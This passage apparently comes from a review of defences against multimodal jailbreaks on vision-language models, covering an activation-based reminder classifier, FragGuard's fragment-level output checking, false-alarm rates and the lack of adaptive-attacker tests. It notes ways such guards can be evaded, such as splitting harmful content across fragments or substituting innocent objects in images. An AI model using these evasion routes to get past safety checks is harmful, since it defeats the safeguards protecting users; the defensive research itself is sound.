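The classifier is less precise than the low refusal rates suggest. Based on its published scores, it flagged about 14% of the harmless prompts in a test with 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most of these false alarms probably do little damage, because the model has learned to continue normally after a reminder when the subject is harmless.

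The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so a company that uses someone else's model through an API can't add it. It also depends on the model representing the request as harmful at some point, so a request that shows an innocent object in place of a harmful one, as in Azulay and colleagues' tests, might not trigger the reminder. No test covered conversations or reasoning models, although the idea resembles the early interventions in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*.

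### Checking the finished reply

Das, Jawad and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, present FragGuard, which waits until the model has finished its reply. It cuts the reply into fragments of equal length and has three text models score each one for harm: OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 70B. The overall score is the highest that any model gives to any fragment:

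T = max over models j and fragments k of T(j, k)

If T exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the whole reply with a refusal. The fragments are meant to expose a short harmful passage in a long, mostly harmless reply. FragGuard needs no training.

The researchers tested it with a three-turn attack on MM-SafetyBench pictures with a printed description of a harmful activity. They also had the same three models check each reply as a whole. The table gives attack success rates.

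| Target model | No defence | Whole reply checked | FragGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 91.5% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 13.5% | 8.1% |

Most of the benefit came from checking the reply at all, and cutting it into fragments lowered the attack success rate by another 3 to 5 points. Human reviewers checked 65 defended replies from each model and found the same success rates as the automated judges. FragGuard did even better in a second set of experiments, with no successful attacks on GPT-4o in the final turn. However, Mistral 7B was both defender and judge in those experiments. A reply reached the judge unchanged only if the same model had already accepted it, so these results are weaker evidence of how well the defence works.

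Fragments also increase the cost and the risk of false alarms. With N fragments, FragGuard makes 3N checks, compared with three for the whole reply. If each check has an independent probability f of wrongly flagging a harmless passage, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)³ᴺ

With f = 1% and six fragments, that is about 17%, compared with 3% for the whole reply. Real errors are not independent, and a shorter passage may be easier to judge, so the actual rates could be quite different from these. Das and colleagues tested only one harmless question about one picture, which isn't enough to estimate them. They didn't measure delay, but users would have to wait for the whole reply and all its checks before reading anything.

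The text models receive the fragments without the picture or the conversation, so FragGuard, like other text-only guards, could miss directions that solve a forbidden maze. It could also let a recipe through if onions, stock and cheese were listed in separate fragments. In principle, a guard that reads the full exchange is better suited to such replies, and LLaVAShield does this when it rates the assistant's side. Nobody has compared FragGuard and LLaVAShield on the same replies.

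### False alarms in ordinary use

Most users aren't attackers, so a modest false-alarm rate can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. At the rates measured on VLGuard's test set, LLaVAShield would catch about 99 of them and flag about 3,400 harmless requests. GPT-5-mini would catch about 77 and flag about 180. Ordinary requests may be easier to classify than the test cases, but a developer would have to check this before using either guard to block requests automatically.

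A developer could reduce false alarms by blocking only what both guards flag. This would wrongly flag at most about 2% of harmless requests, but it would miss at least 23% of harmful ones, because GPT-5-mini alone misses that many. Blocking whatever either guard flags would catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. Adding more checks therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

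The response to a flag also matters. A warning or reminder lets the model continue if the request turns out to be harmless, while COMIC and FragGuard withhold the answer. A guard that raises many false alarms may still be useful for choosing which conversations get a slower, more careful check.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

No published test of these defences lets the attacker adapt to them. *COMIC* leaves adaptive attackers to future work. Tang and colleagues altered pictures to make the target models comply, but they don't describe altering them to get past the classifier or the reminder. The attacks on LLaVAShield, SafeMT's moderator and FragGuard used no feedback from the defence.

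The reported success rates are therefore best read as results against attackers who don't know about the defence or don't respond to it. Attacks can succeed much more often when they adapt to their target, as MM-Plan did when its planner had trained against the target model. Anthropic's automated attacker shows that developers can run adaptive tests on a complete system, at least in cybersecurity.

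A fair test would give an automated attacker a fixed number of queries and let it see the defended system's replies, including refusals. Testers would run the attacker on wrapper images, basis images and full conversations, then send harmless versions of the same material to the system without changing its thresholds. If they reported the attack success rate, the share of harmless requests refused and the added delay from that one set-up, developers could compare defences that currently have no common test.
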